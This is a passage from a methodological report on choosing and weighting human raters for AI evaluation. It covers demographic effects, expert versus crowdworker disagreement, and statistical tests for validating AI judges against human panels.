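An ID number can't help the model predict ratings from someone who wasn't in the training data, so the ID result in the last column is expected. The result for traits is more informative, because if the model had learned how, say, older women tend to rate politeness, that should have helped it predict ratings from older women who weren't in the training data.

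Orlikowski and colleagues investigated why the traits had helped with familiar raters by comparing people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data with people who shared a common combination. Nearly all the improvement was for people with unique combinations, and the traits gave no consistent benefit for the rest. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her just as an ID number would, so the model can learn her personal habits from it.

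The paper cites a conflicting result from a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings and rater IDs made them worse. All the raters in the five datasets were from the United States, so the experiment couldn't test how well nationality predicts a rater's judgments.

This experiment is also limited as a test of weighting, because it scored models on whether they picked the right rating for each person, while weighting depends on group averages. As in the simulation with offensive tweets, groups can differ in how often they give an answer and still share the same most likely answer. If 65% of one group and 80% of another call a comment offensive, the best guess for anyone in either group is "offensive", so knowing the group doesn't improve the guess, even though the averages differ by 15 points. The experiment is therefore strong evidence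 that four demographic traits do little to predict an individual rater's judgments, but weaker evidence against modest differences between groups.

A developer can check candidate traits by splitting the data by annotator, so that no rater appears in both the training and test sets. If a trait improves predictions only for raters already in the training data, the model may just be using it to identify them.

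### Variation between items and between people

Another approach is to divide the variation in ratings among its sources. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) did this for English and Spanish tweets, each of which six people had labelled as sexist or not. Their regression estimated how much the labels varied across tweets, annotators and languages, with separate terms for the annotators' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region.

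On the model's log-odds scale, the variance was 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for language. Every logistic model of this kind also has a fixed residual variance of π²/3, or 3.29, which brings the total to 42.85. Tweets therefore account for 79% of the total variance, annotators for 13%, language for under 1% and the residual for 8%.

The 8% that the paper's abstract mistakenly attributes to demographics is the residual. The model handles demographics in separate terms that aren't part of the total, so these figures don't give a demographic share. They show that the choice of tweet matters far more than the choice of annotator, and that annotators differ considerably even after the model accounts for their recorded traits.

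The same analysis shows how easily a demographic effect can appear where there is little evidence for one. Gender and age were highly significant when the researchers treated every label as independent, but neither was when they accounted for each person having labelled many tweets. A woman who labels 100 tweets provides a lot of information about her own habits but little about women in general.

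Some effects remained. Annotators with only a high school education had 37% lower odds of calling a tweet sexist than similar annotators with a bachelor's degree. This lowers the probability from 50% to 39% for a tweet that would split the graduates evenly, but only from 95% to 92% for a tweet that nearly all of them would call sexist. Annotators living in Africa had much lower odds of calling a tweet sexist, and Black annotators had higher odds, so the two effects partly cancel for a Black annotator in Africa. Weighting by ethnicity alone could therefore move the estimate in the wrong direction.

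Maurer and colleagues looked for demographic effects that would appear again with new raters in D3CODE, an international dataset in which 4,309 people rated online comments for toxicity. Each comment received an average of 32 ratings. They randomly divided the raters into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately. Their method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, and they counted an effect only if its 90% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, still excluded zero.

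Only one rater characteristic, a moral attitude called "care", had an effect of its own in both halves. People score high on care if they think it very important to protect the vulnerable from harm. Age, gender and country had no such effect in both halves, though some of them mattered in combination. Among raters in Egypt, for instance, ratings varied with age and with how well off people felt. About 40% of the effects that survived were interactions between a rater's characteristics and the offensive words in a comment. Women, for example, may rate comments with slurs about prostitution as more toxic.

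Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves, even though the comments and instructions were the same and the raters were demographically similar. A developer who chooses weighting traits by searching one set of raters for significant differences will probably pick some whose differences wouldn't recur in another set. But the method is deliberately strict, so an effect that failed the test may not be zero.

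Two other datasets gave similar results, and no rater characteristic remained predictive on its own. In one, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In the other, the oldest conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, but the pattern was reversed among liberals. If effects like these are common, a correction for age alone will be too large for some items and too small for others.

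### Why small effects can change rankings

These studies found that demographic traits explain little of raters' judgments, which seems to conflict with evidence that model rankings change with the raters. Kirk and colleagues found that llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than in the overall PRISM ranking of 21 models, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa than in the overall ranking.

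Chance partly explains why the two findings seem to conflict. PRISM has only 60 participants who live in Asia and 118 who live in Africa, and when Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the top ten models were nearly tied. But the two findings would be compatible even without noise, because the share of variance explained is a poor guide to the error in an average.

Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, and 45% of the first and 55% of the second prefer answer A, so 50% prefer it overall. The variance of a yes-or-no verdict is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.05 away from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.05², or 0.0025, and group membership explains 1% of the total variance. But a pool of raters drawn entirely from the second group gives an estimate of 55%, an error of 5 points, and a pool with 70% from that group gives 52%, an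 error of 2 points.

The error grows in proportion to the gap between the groups, while the explained variance grows with its square. For two equal groups whose combined preference is 50%, the figures are:

| Gap between groups | Variance explained | Error if the pool is all one group | Error if the pool is 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.25% | 2.5 points | 1 point |
| 10 points | 1% | 5 points | 2 points |
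| 20 points | 4% | 10 points | 4 points |
| 30 points | 9% | 15 points | 6 points |

In the health example, too, age explains only about 4% of the variance in the pool's verdicts, yet it produces a composition error of 10 points because the pool's age mix differs so much from the population's.

An error of 2 or 5 points changes the predicted winner only when the contest is close. A pool that is 2 points too favourable to A picks the wrong answer if 49% of users prefer A, but the right one if 67% do. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) reports that people chose AI answers modified to reduce risks 66.8% of the time. Raters with no annotation experience had about 30% lower odds of choosing the modified answer. If that reduction is applied to the overall figure, about 58% of them would still prefer it, so a pool of only beginners would pick the same winner. The study found no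 significant effect of location, language or experience on the overall preference.

Neighbouring models on a leaderboard are often nearly equal, so a small shift in the pool of raters can reorder several of them while barely changing the gap between the best and worst models. The errors may also accumulate in training. If one group consistently prefers longer answers by a few points and the pool contains too many of its members, the error favours longer answers across thousands of pairs.

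### When a panel chooses for everyone

Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when some people's ratings decide which model everyone uses. A panel of PRISM participants chose its favourite among the existing models, and the researchers measured how much other participants liked that model. This took fewer resources than the ideal experiment, which would have trained a new model on each group's feedback.

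The researchers drew seven kinds of panel. Four had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample built to match the census. The other three had 100 people who were all men, all white, or all 45 or over. Each panel chose the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers repeated the draws many times for each kind and recorded how the chosen models fared with the whole sample, with people who weren't male, with non-white people, and with people under 45.

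They measured welfare in two ways. The first was a model's average rating on a scale from 1 to 100, which assumes that people use the scale in the same way. The second was how often people picked the model's answer as the best of those on screen, which doesn't require that assumption. For the second measure, the panels also chose models by how often their members had picked each one. The results were similar for both measures and for both the UK and the US.

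Smaller panels were more likely to choose a worse model. Panels of 100 US men did worse for the whole US sample than representative panels of 100, and panels from one group generally did worse for people outside it. But panels of 100 white people appeared to do better for the whole US sample than representative panels of 100, though they left non-white people worse off.

It seems odd that an unrepresentative panel could serve the population better than a representative one. Kirk and colleagues point out that an average can conceal how a minority fares, and an invented example shows how both results can occur together. Suppose 70% of a population is white and the average ratings of two models are as follows:

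| | White people | Non-white people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 60 | 67.0 |
| Model Y | 66 | 68 | 66.6 |

Across the whole population, X is rated only 0.4 points higher on average. If people's individual preferences between the models vary with a standard deviation of about 20 points, a representative panel of 100 will pick X only 58% of the time. Among white people the difference is 4 points, so a white panel of the same size will pick X about 98% of the time. Using a white panel instead of a representative one therefore raises the expected rating for everyone from 66.8 to 67.0, but lowers it for non-white people from 63.4 to 60.2.

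In this example, the white panel does well only because its favourite also happens to be the population's. If the population as a whole had slightly preferred Y, the same panel would have chosen wrongly almost every time. A developer can't know in advance whether the two favourites match, so the example supports reporting results by group rather than recruiting only from the majority.

The experiment can't show whether the groups wanted different things from a model or talked about different subjects. PRISM participants chose their own topics, and some choices varied with demographics. Older people, for instance, asked more about elections and travel. A group might therefore favour a model because it answers that group's usual questions well.

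The most popular model in the US sample won only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others, so no choice of panel would have satisfied most people. Demographics affected which model won, but most of the disagreement would have remained even with a perfectly representative panel.

### Choosing traits to weight by

Survey statisticians have a rule for deciding which traits to use. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, showed that weighting by a trait reduces bias only if the trait is related both to who takes part and to the answers they give. Its effect on precision depends mainly on the answers:

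| Is the trait related to verdicts? | Is it related to being in the pool? | Effect on bias | Effect on sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | None | None |
| No | Yes | None | Increases |
| Yes | No | None | Decreases |
| Yes | Yes | Usually decreases | Decreases |

The second row describes an easy mistake, which is to correct an imbalance that looks serious in an audit but doesn't bias the estimate. Suppose 80% of the health assistant's raters live in cities, compared with 50% of its users, but city and country people prefer A at the same rate. Weighting by location would leave the estimate at 60% and raise its standard error by a quarter, from about 1.5 points to 1.9. Little and Vartivarian conclude that the most important thing to look for in a trait is its relation to the answers, followed by its relation to taking part.

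The best test of this advice is the Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018), which compared more than 30,000 interviews with people who had signed up for online surveys against 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting. Weighting by age, sex, race, education and region reduced it only to 7.6. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity removed another 1.4 points, and the best combination of traits and method reduced the error to 6.0. More elaborate statistical methods never improved on the simplest one by more than 0.3 points.

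The added traits reduced error most on the questions they were most closely related to. For political engagement, such as voting, the average error was 22.3 points before weighting. Weighting on demographics reduced it by 2.9 points, and adding the political traits brought it down to 10.6. The choice of traits also changed estimates of opinions that have no benchmark. Estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, fell from 51% to 46% when the researchers added the political traits, which appeared closer to other polls.

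Weighting increased the error on personal finances. The samples were poorer than the public but better educated. Correcting for education gave more weight to less educated people, who tend to have less money, so the weighted sample became poorer still. A measure of people's economic situation might have prevented this. Developers could run into a similar problem if their raters are highly educated but have unusually little money or spare time.

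Age, sex and education are a reasonable start for AI ratings, but the most useful additions are probably attitudes and experience related to the task. For the health assistant, these might include confidence with computers, experience of chronic illness, and trust in doctors. The annotation studies offer some support, since "care" still predicted judgments in D3CODE when the simple demographic traits no longer did. They don't prove that weighting by such attitudes would improve an estimate of chatbot preferences, because none of them compared a weighted estimate with the target population's own judgments.

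An attitude can also be too similar to the judgment it predicts to be useful. In a fourth dataset that Maurer and colleagues analysed, the two characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in every subset were whether raters were fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. A developer who already knew how many people in the target population wanted a comment removed would have little need for raters.

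Weighting also requires population figures. Mercer and colleagues took demographics from the census bureau and combined them with party, ideology and religion from other surveys. These sources cover all adults, so the health assistant's developer would have to survey its users to get figures for them. The figures also need updating. Mercer and colleagues warn that weighting to old figures for party support could hide a real change in opinion.

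Different traits predict different judgments, so one set of weights may not suit every question. The health assistant's developer might need to weight by age for helpfulness and by gender for toxicity. In simulations, Little and Vartivarian tested a simple compromise, weighting a result only when doing so lowered its estimated total error, which includes both bias and noise. This did somewhat better than weighting everything. But their error estimate assumes exchangeability, so it can't detect any difference that remains within groups.

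## Experts, crowdworkers and users rating the same material

Weighting can make the health assistant's raters resemble its users in age or trust in doctors, but the raters may still approach the task differently. Clinicians have training that most users lack. Crowdworkers follow a client's instructions for pay, while users have a problem to solve and may act on the answer. If a developer hires only clinicians, the pool contains no ordinary users to weight up, so overlap fails completely. The prediction then depends on whether clinicians happen to judge as users do.

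The best way to compare two kinds of rater is to have both judge the same items, but few datasets allow this. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examined 13 collections of ratings that might be used to validate AI judges. Only one, SummEval, had two separate panels rating the outputs of several systems in enough depth to compare the panels item by item.

### Two reliable panels that disagree

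SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, one by each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan averaged each panel's ratings and calculated how strongly the averages correlated with each other and with scores from an AI judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5.

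| Quality | Experts and crowd | AI judge and experts | AI judge and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.040 | 0.568 | 0.030 | 0.627 |
| Consistency | 0.006 | 0.605 | 0.025 | 0.628 |
| Fluency | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.028 | 0.618 |
| Relevance | 0.072 | 0.594 | 0.073 | 0.613 |

The experts' ratings are almost useless for predicting the crowd's. SummEval reported this in 2021 and relied on the experts. Narayanan shows that, as a result, an AI judge's scores look well validated against the experts (an average correlation of 0.55) and worthless against the crowd (0.04). Across six versions of the judge, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The expert panel predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the largest judge did.

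*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports a similar result using Krippendorff's alpha, which also penalises differences in score level. Alpha between the crowd and the experts was near zero for coherence and relevance and below −0.3 for consistency and fluency. The crowd's most common score was 4 for every quality, while the experts' varied.

Carelessness seems an obvious explanation, but careless raters wouldn't agree with each other as these crowdworkers did. The usual measure of such agreement is *reliability*, the share of the variation in a panel's average ratings that isn't noise from individual raters. If two single raters correlate at R₁, the average of k raters has a reliability of

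R_k = k R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) R₁)

For coherence, R₁ is 0.49 among crowdworkers, so the average of five has a reliability of 0.83. The average of three experts has a reliability of 0.79. The two panels' averages correlated at 0.04, but they would have correlated at about √(0.83 × 0.79), or 0.81, if the panels had measured the same thing and differed only through noise.

A reliability check would have missed this problem, because it compares crowdworkers only with other crowdworkers. It gives a high figure even if they all respond to the same irrelevant feature. Narayanan therefore recommends also calculating *eta-squared* (η²), the share of the variation in ratings that follows whatever the developer wants to compare, which here is the 16 systems:

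η² = Σ n_s (ȳ_s − ȳ)² / Σ (y_i − ȳ)²

Here y_i is the rating of one summary, ȳ is the average of all the ratings, ȳ_s is the average for system s, and n_s is the number of summaries from that system. Eta-squared is 0 if every system has the same average and 1 if the system alone determines the rating. Random ratings would give about 15/1,599, or 0.009, because the 16 system averages would rarely be exactly equal. The same formula can measure how much the ratings depend on the article.

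| Rater | η² by system | η² by article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.006–0.012 | 0.11–0.16 |
| AI judge | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |

The crowd's ratings separated the systems no better than random numbers would, so a developer couldn't use them to choose the best one. The ratings did vary with the article, perhaps because some stories are easier to follow. A low η² is a warning if there is good reason to think the systems differ, but ratings with a high η² aren't necessarily valid. Scoring summaries by length alone would give an η² of 0.34 in this dataset.

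Narayanan could not identify the cause of the disagreement. Both panels received the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second. Alpha among the experts rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. Among the crowdworkers, who rated once and alone, it was 0.49. Seeing colleagues' scores can increase agreement among experts, but it doesn't readily explain why their ratings had almost nothing in common with the crowdworkers' ratings.

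An error in the data could also produce this pattern. If someone had attached the crowdworkers' ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other, and their ratings would vary by article but not by system. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, but Narayanan's checks of the data would not have caught one.

One dataset can't show how often two reliable panels disagree this much. Narayanan also warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work. SummEval's crowdworkers were screened native English speakers who earned an average of $12 an hour.

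### Errors that take skill to find

An earlier study of machine translation gives better evidence that the raters' skill matters. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators score the same translations from 0 to 6. For each of two language pairs, they compared ten sets of translations, some by machines and some by people. The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For Chinese to English, the crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh.

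One of the German translations was a human translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation, while the crowdworkers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues take this as evidence that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. A second group of professionals, who marked individual errors instead of giving scores, produced nearly the same rankings as the first. But the professionals gave three ratings per passage and the crowdworkers only one, so noise may explain part of the difference between their rankings.

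*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that the studies supporting crowdsourced evaluation used older translation systems, so their findings may not apply to better ones. People can spot a garbled sentence without knowing the source language, but they need to know both languages to notice that a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning. The same probably applies to chatbots. As their obvious mistakes disappear, the remaining ones take more skill to find, so raters who were good enough for one model may not be for its successor.

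Less skilled raters can still pick the better of two answers when the difference in quality is large. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compares advice about medicines from physicians and from ChatGPT. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each compared 70 pairs of answers, and all three preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. But the beginner found factual errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. A developer could have relied on any one of them to identify the better source, but their estimates of ChatGPT's error rate varied too much to rely on just one.

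Experts also differ among themselves. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared answers by AMIE, a medical AI system, with answers by the people who wrote the cases, without knowing which was which. Residents, who are still in training, preferred AMIE 67% of the time, fellows 55%, and consultants, the most senior group, 36%. AMIE's overall figure of 52.7% therefore depends on the panel's mix of seniority, and a panel of consultants alone would have reversed the result.

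Crowdworkers may not classify material as experts do, even with written instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 165 US crowdworkers received coding rules for classifying texts from academic papers. They agreed with the original human coders less than those coders agreed with each other.

### Comparing chatbot answers

The difference between experts and crowdworkers seems smaller when they choose between chatbot answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. Both groups' judgments ranked the six models in the same order.

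Some of those reversals would occur even if experts and crowdworkers judged alike. Suppose every rater has an 82% chance of picking the better answer in any pair. When two raters agree with each other and two others also agree with each other, the two groups would still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time by chance. Comparing two groups of the same kind would show how much of the 9.2% is noise, but Jha doesn't do this.

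The identical rankings are also weak evidence, because there were only six models. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by up to 2.8 percentage points. Jha estimates that shifts of this size would change the order of a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time.

Three AI judges agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with its experts, the reverse of the pattern in SummEval. Developers therefore can't assume that an AI judge will agree more with experts than with crowdworkers.

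Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, reach a more favourable conclusion about crowdworkers. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system bases its answers on search results. Five crowdworkers compared each pair of answers on seven qualities, such as coverage and logical coherence. Average alpha was only 0.19, but it rose to 0.41 when the researchers used a statistical model to identify and remove roughly the least competent quarter of workers. It reached 0.48 when they also set aside pairs without a clear majority on most qualities. When workers instead scored answers one at a time, alpha was only 0.21 even after the same correction for competence.

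Removing the people and pairs with the most disagreement raises alpha whether or not the ratings are valid. Gienapp and colleagues compared the crowd with experts on only 30 pairs, which they had selected as hard to decide. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and they hardly agreed with each other either. Their disagreement suggests the pairs really were close, but the comparison doesn't show whether crowdworkers match experts on ordinary pairs.

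GPT-4o barely agreed with the crowd (alpha between 0.00 and 0.16), and Gienapp and colleagues conclude that it judges poorly. SummEval suggests that the model might have agreed much better with a different panel, but we can't tell without expert verdicts on the ordinary pairs.

### Users and onlookers

Raters with the same skills may still disagree if one took part in a conversation and the other only read it. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers chatted with an AI model and rated the conversation. For 96 of the conversations, three other people read the transcript and rated it as if they had been the user.

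Users liked a conversation more when they felt the chatbot's style matched their own (correlation of 0.75 for conversations about feelings and 0.67 for those about facts). The onlookers' ratings of the same match correlated only weakly with how much users liked the conversation. One user who was excited about moving out west gave the conversation 1 out of 5, while the onlookers gave it an average of 3.67. The onlookers also agreed little with each other (alpha below 0.25), so part of the gap between their ratings and the users' is noise.

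Some qualities are easier than others to judge from a transcript. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers rate 200 conversations about films from the point of view of the person seeking a recommendation. The average of about five ratings per conversation had a reliability of 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for humanness. The original film seekers gave no ratings on these scales, so even the figure for satisfaction doesn't show that the crowdworkers were right.

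The better proxy can depend on whether the target is an expert standard or the user's experience. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Experts and crowdworkers rated 21 components of empathy, such as whether the supporter validated the person's emotions. The crowdworkers' average rating was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 components.

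The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between experts and the crowd. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. One crowd group had received an hour's training but still didn't match the experts' consistency.

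The people who had sought support also rated the replies on nine of the components. On six of these, the crowdworkers agreed with them more closely (median kappa 0.33) than the experts did (0.11). If the target is how supported people feel, the crowdworkers are the better proxy, though still a poor one. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowdworkers and support seekers may both have given generous ratings. Kappa is higher when scores are similar, so two generous groups can appear to agree even if they differ on which replies are best.

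### What users and paid annotators reward

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares the preferences recorded in several large datasets. Its method finds recurring differences between paired answers, such as a joke or a refusal, and estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length. For the comparison, an AI model labeled the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset.

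People on Reddit and LMArena favoured flippant jokes, while the paid annotators in Anthropic's early preference data disliked them. An informal tone helped an answer on both sites but hurt it in PRISM, whose participants were also paid. The groups differed most on safety. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on LMArena, while in Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered that chance by 14 points.

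These comparisons don't isolate the effect of being a user, because the groups judged different material. A joke is less welcome in PRISM's conversations about controversial subjects than in a casual Reddit thread. LMArena's visitors write their own prompts, so many who voted against a refusal had presumably made the refused request themselves.

The difference still matters to a developer who trains on the data. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on LMArena's votes picked the right answer 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. After they reversed 1,000 votes against refusals in the training data, the model scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other parts of the test. The votes may accurately record what LMArena's users want, but other people can suffer if a model helps with a dangerous request, so users' preferences alone are the wrong target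 for such cases.

### When to rely on experts

The strongest argument for experts is that users would often change their minds if they knew what an expert knows. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* checked 50 responses from people's conversations with AI models. Twelve made factual claims, and nine of those contained errors. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. The numbers are small, but they show why a preference is poor evidence of accuracy. Expertise doesn't require a professional qualification, since one user who knew a lot about Italian comics caught the model inventing facts.

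The same argument applies to some judgments about safety. A toxicologist is better qualified than most users to judge whether instructions could hurt someone. But how much risk to accept in return for useful information is a question of values, which training in toxicology doesn't answer.

On matters of taste, there may be no correct answer for an expert to find. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 people trained in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers to compare pairs of short literary passages. Each pair had one passage by a trained writer and one by an AI model, both imitating the same famous author, and readers didn't know which was which. When the AI was given only instructions and examples, the paper's odds ratios imply that the trained readers preferred its writing about 27% of the time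 and the general readers about 57%.

A publisher who relied on the trained readers would therefore have wrongly predicted which writing general readers preferred. The trained readers agreed with each other much more than general readers did (a kappa of 0.41, against 0.08), but they were no better at predicting the public's choice. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI's writing, at 58% and 70%.

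Experts may notice flaws that would eventually bother everyone. Clichés explained some of the trained readers' dislike of the first set of AI passages, and general readers might tire of clichés over a whole novel. The experiment can't test this, because no passage was longer than 450 words. The trained readers also came from the same group as the human writers, though none judged their own work. The public is the better panel for predicting what the public enjoys now, but the case for experts is stronger if the goal is to predict what readers will still admire after spending a long time with it.

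Health advice involves both facts and taste. According to *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice on diabetes, patients compare an answer with having no information, while physicians compare it with what good care requires. The two groups rated different answers, so the study can't measure how far they disagree. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated AI answers to medical questions. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Choosing the answers one group rates higher may therefore mean choosing ones the other rates lower, though the evidence is weak with so few raters.

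Averaging the two groups' verdicts can favor a dangerous answer. Suppose 90% of users prefer an answer with a dangerous omission, and 80% of clinicians notice the omission and reject the answer. In a pool with equal numbers of each, the dangerous answer wins with 55% of the vote. Splitting the rating task avoids this if clinicians remove unsafe answers before users choose among the rest.

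## AI judges as stand-ins for a population

An *AI judge* is a language model that rates or compares answers in place of a person. Developers can afford to have one judge every answer a system gives, while most can afford human verdicts on only a small share. But a model has no age or education, so a developer can't weight it as a member of a group in the target population. To find out whether its verdicts match the population's, the developer has to collect some of the population's verdicts and compare.

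### The human ceiling

When people disagree, no judge can agree with all of them. The health assistant's developer therefore needs to know how well one user's verdicts predict another's, which is called the *human ceiling*. Measuring it requires several ratings of each item from the target population, because a single rating can't show disagreement.

Of the assistant's users, 44% prefer A and 56% prefer B, so two users picked at random agree 51% of the time (0.44² + 0.56²). A judge that always picks B agrees with a random user 56% of the time. It beats the "ceiling" because it always sides with the majority, which many users don't. Splitting the result by age gives a different picture:

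| Users | Agree with another user from the same row | Agree with a judge that picks B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51% | 56% |
| 55 or over | 58% | 70% |
| Under 55 | 54.5% | 35% |

A developer who reported only the top row would conclude that the judge predicts users' judgments better than another user does, even though it does worse than a coin toss for younger users.

The ceiling varies greatly with the task. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three experts checked 1,994 AI answers against reference answers, and their average kappa was 0.80. Of the 54 AI judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, but only 27 also agreed with individual experts at least about as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Consistent harshness lowers a judge's agreement with the experts but not its correlation with them. The cutoff for "about as closely"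 came from the spread among only three pairs of experts, so a judge near the cutoff could easily fall on either side.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with a person into a statistical test. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. The developer repeats these steps for each person:

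1. Set that person's ratings aside.
2. On each item, score the judge by the share of the remaining people whose rating it matches, and score the person in the same way.
3. Find the share of items on which the judge scores at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person scores at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin.

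The margin allows for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. If the judge does at least as well as a crowdworker on 80% of items, and the crowdworker does at least as well as the judge on 85%, the margin lowers the crowdworker's figure to 75%. The judge then wins, as long as the data are strong enough to rule out chance. After a correction for running several tests at once, the judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people. For numerical ratings, the score in step 2 is the distance from the other people's ratings.

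Developers should run the test separately for each quality they care about. When Calderon and colleagues tested models on photographs of skin lesions, every model passed for features involving colour but struggled with those involving shape.

The test uses one person's ratings of many items, but crowdworkers often rate only a few items each, and many datasets don't identify them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. If alpha is R among people alone, the judge passes when the replacement lowers it by less than 0.1 × (1 − R), with 95% confidence. For example, if R is 0.40, alpha must stay above 0.34. In simulations, this version accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate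 than people when it had 100 items, and 98% when it had 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt to reason step by step, the judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset. The pass rate rose to 47% when each judge could use the prompt that worked best on each dataset, though this gave it several chances to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and two versions of GPT-5.6 passed on 8 and 9 of 17.

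Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed when rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none did on a dataset about loneliness, where the best judge lowered alpha from 0.90 among people to 0.61. On the DICES chatbot safety ratings, replacing one person with Gemini 3.7 Flash reduced alpha from 0.20 to 0.06.

A pass applies only to the people who supplied the ratings. If the health assistant's developer drew three raters per item from a pool in which 80% are under 55, about half the items (0.8³) would have no rater aged 55 or over. Omar and colleagues also simulated a population with two groups that held different views, and a judge that followed the larger group usually passed. They recommend running the test within each group when a developer wants the judge to represent every group. This requires at least three ratings per item from each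 group.

A pass also means little when people hardly agree. The permitted loss grows with disagreement, and in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs had a lower alpha.

### When more than one answer is acceptable

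Raters can disagree because they want different things, or because they find several answers acceptable but have to pick one. *Forced-choice* rating can't distinguish these cases. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced-choice rating with *response-set* rating, in which raters select every option they consider reasonable.

Here are two populations that would both split 44% to 56% in a forced choice between the health assistant's answers:

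| | Only A is acceptable | Only B is acceptable | Both are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided population | 44% | 56% | 0% |
| Flexible population | 30% | 30% | 40% |

When people in the flexible population have to choose, 14 of the 40 points go to A and 26 to B. A judge that picks A disappoints 56% of the divided population but only 30% of the flexible one. Measured with forced-choice data, the judge would appear equally wrong in both.

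Response sets let a developer check whether most people would accept a judge's pick, which is often what matters for a product. They also distinguish a judge that picks the less popular of two good answers from one that picks an answer people reject. The extra question takes raters more time, so a developer could reserve it for items where forced choices are close.

### How many people a judge is worth

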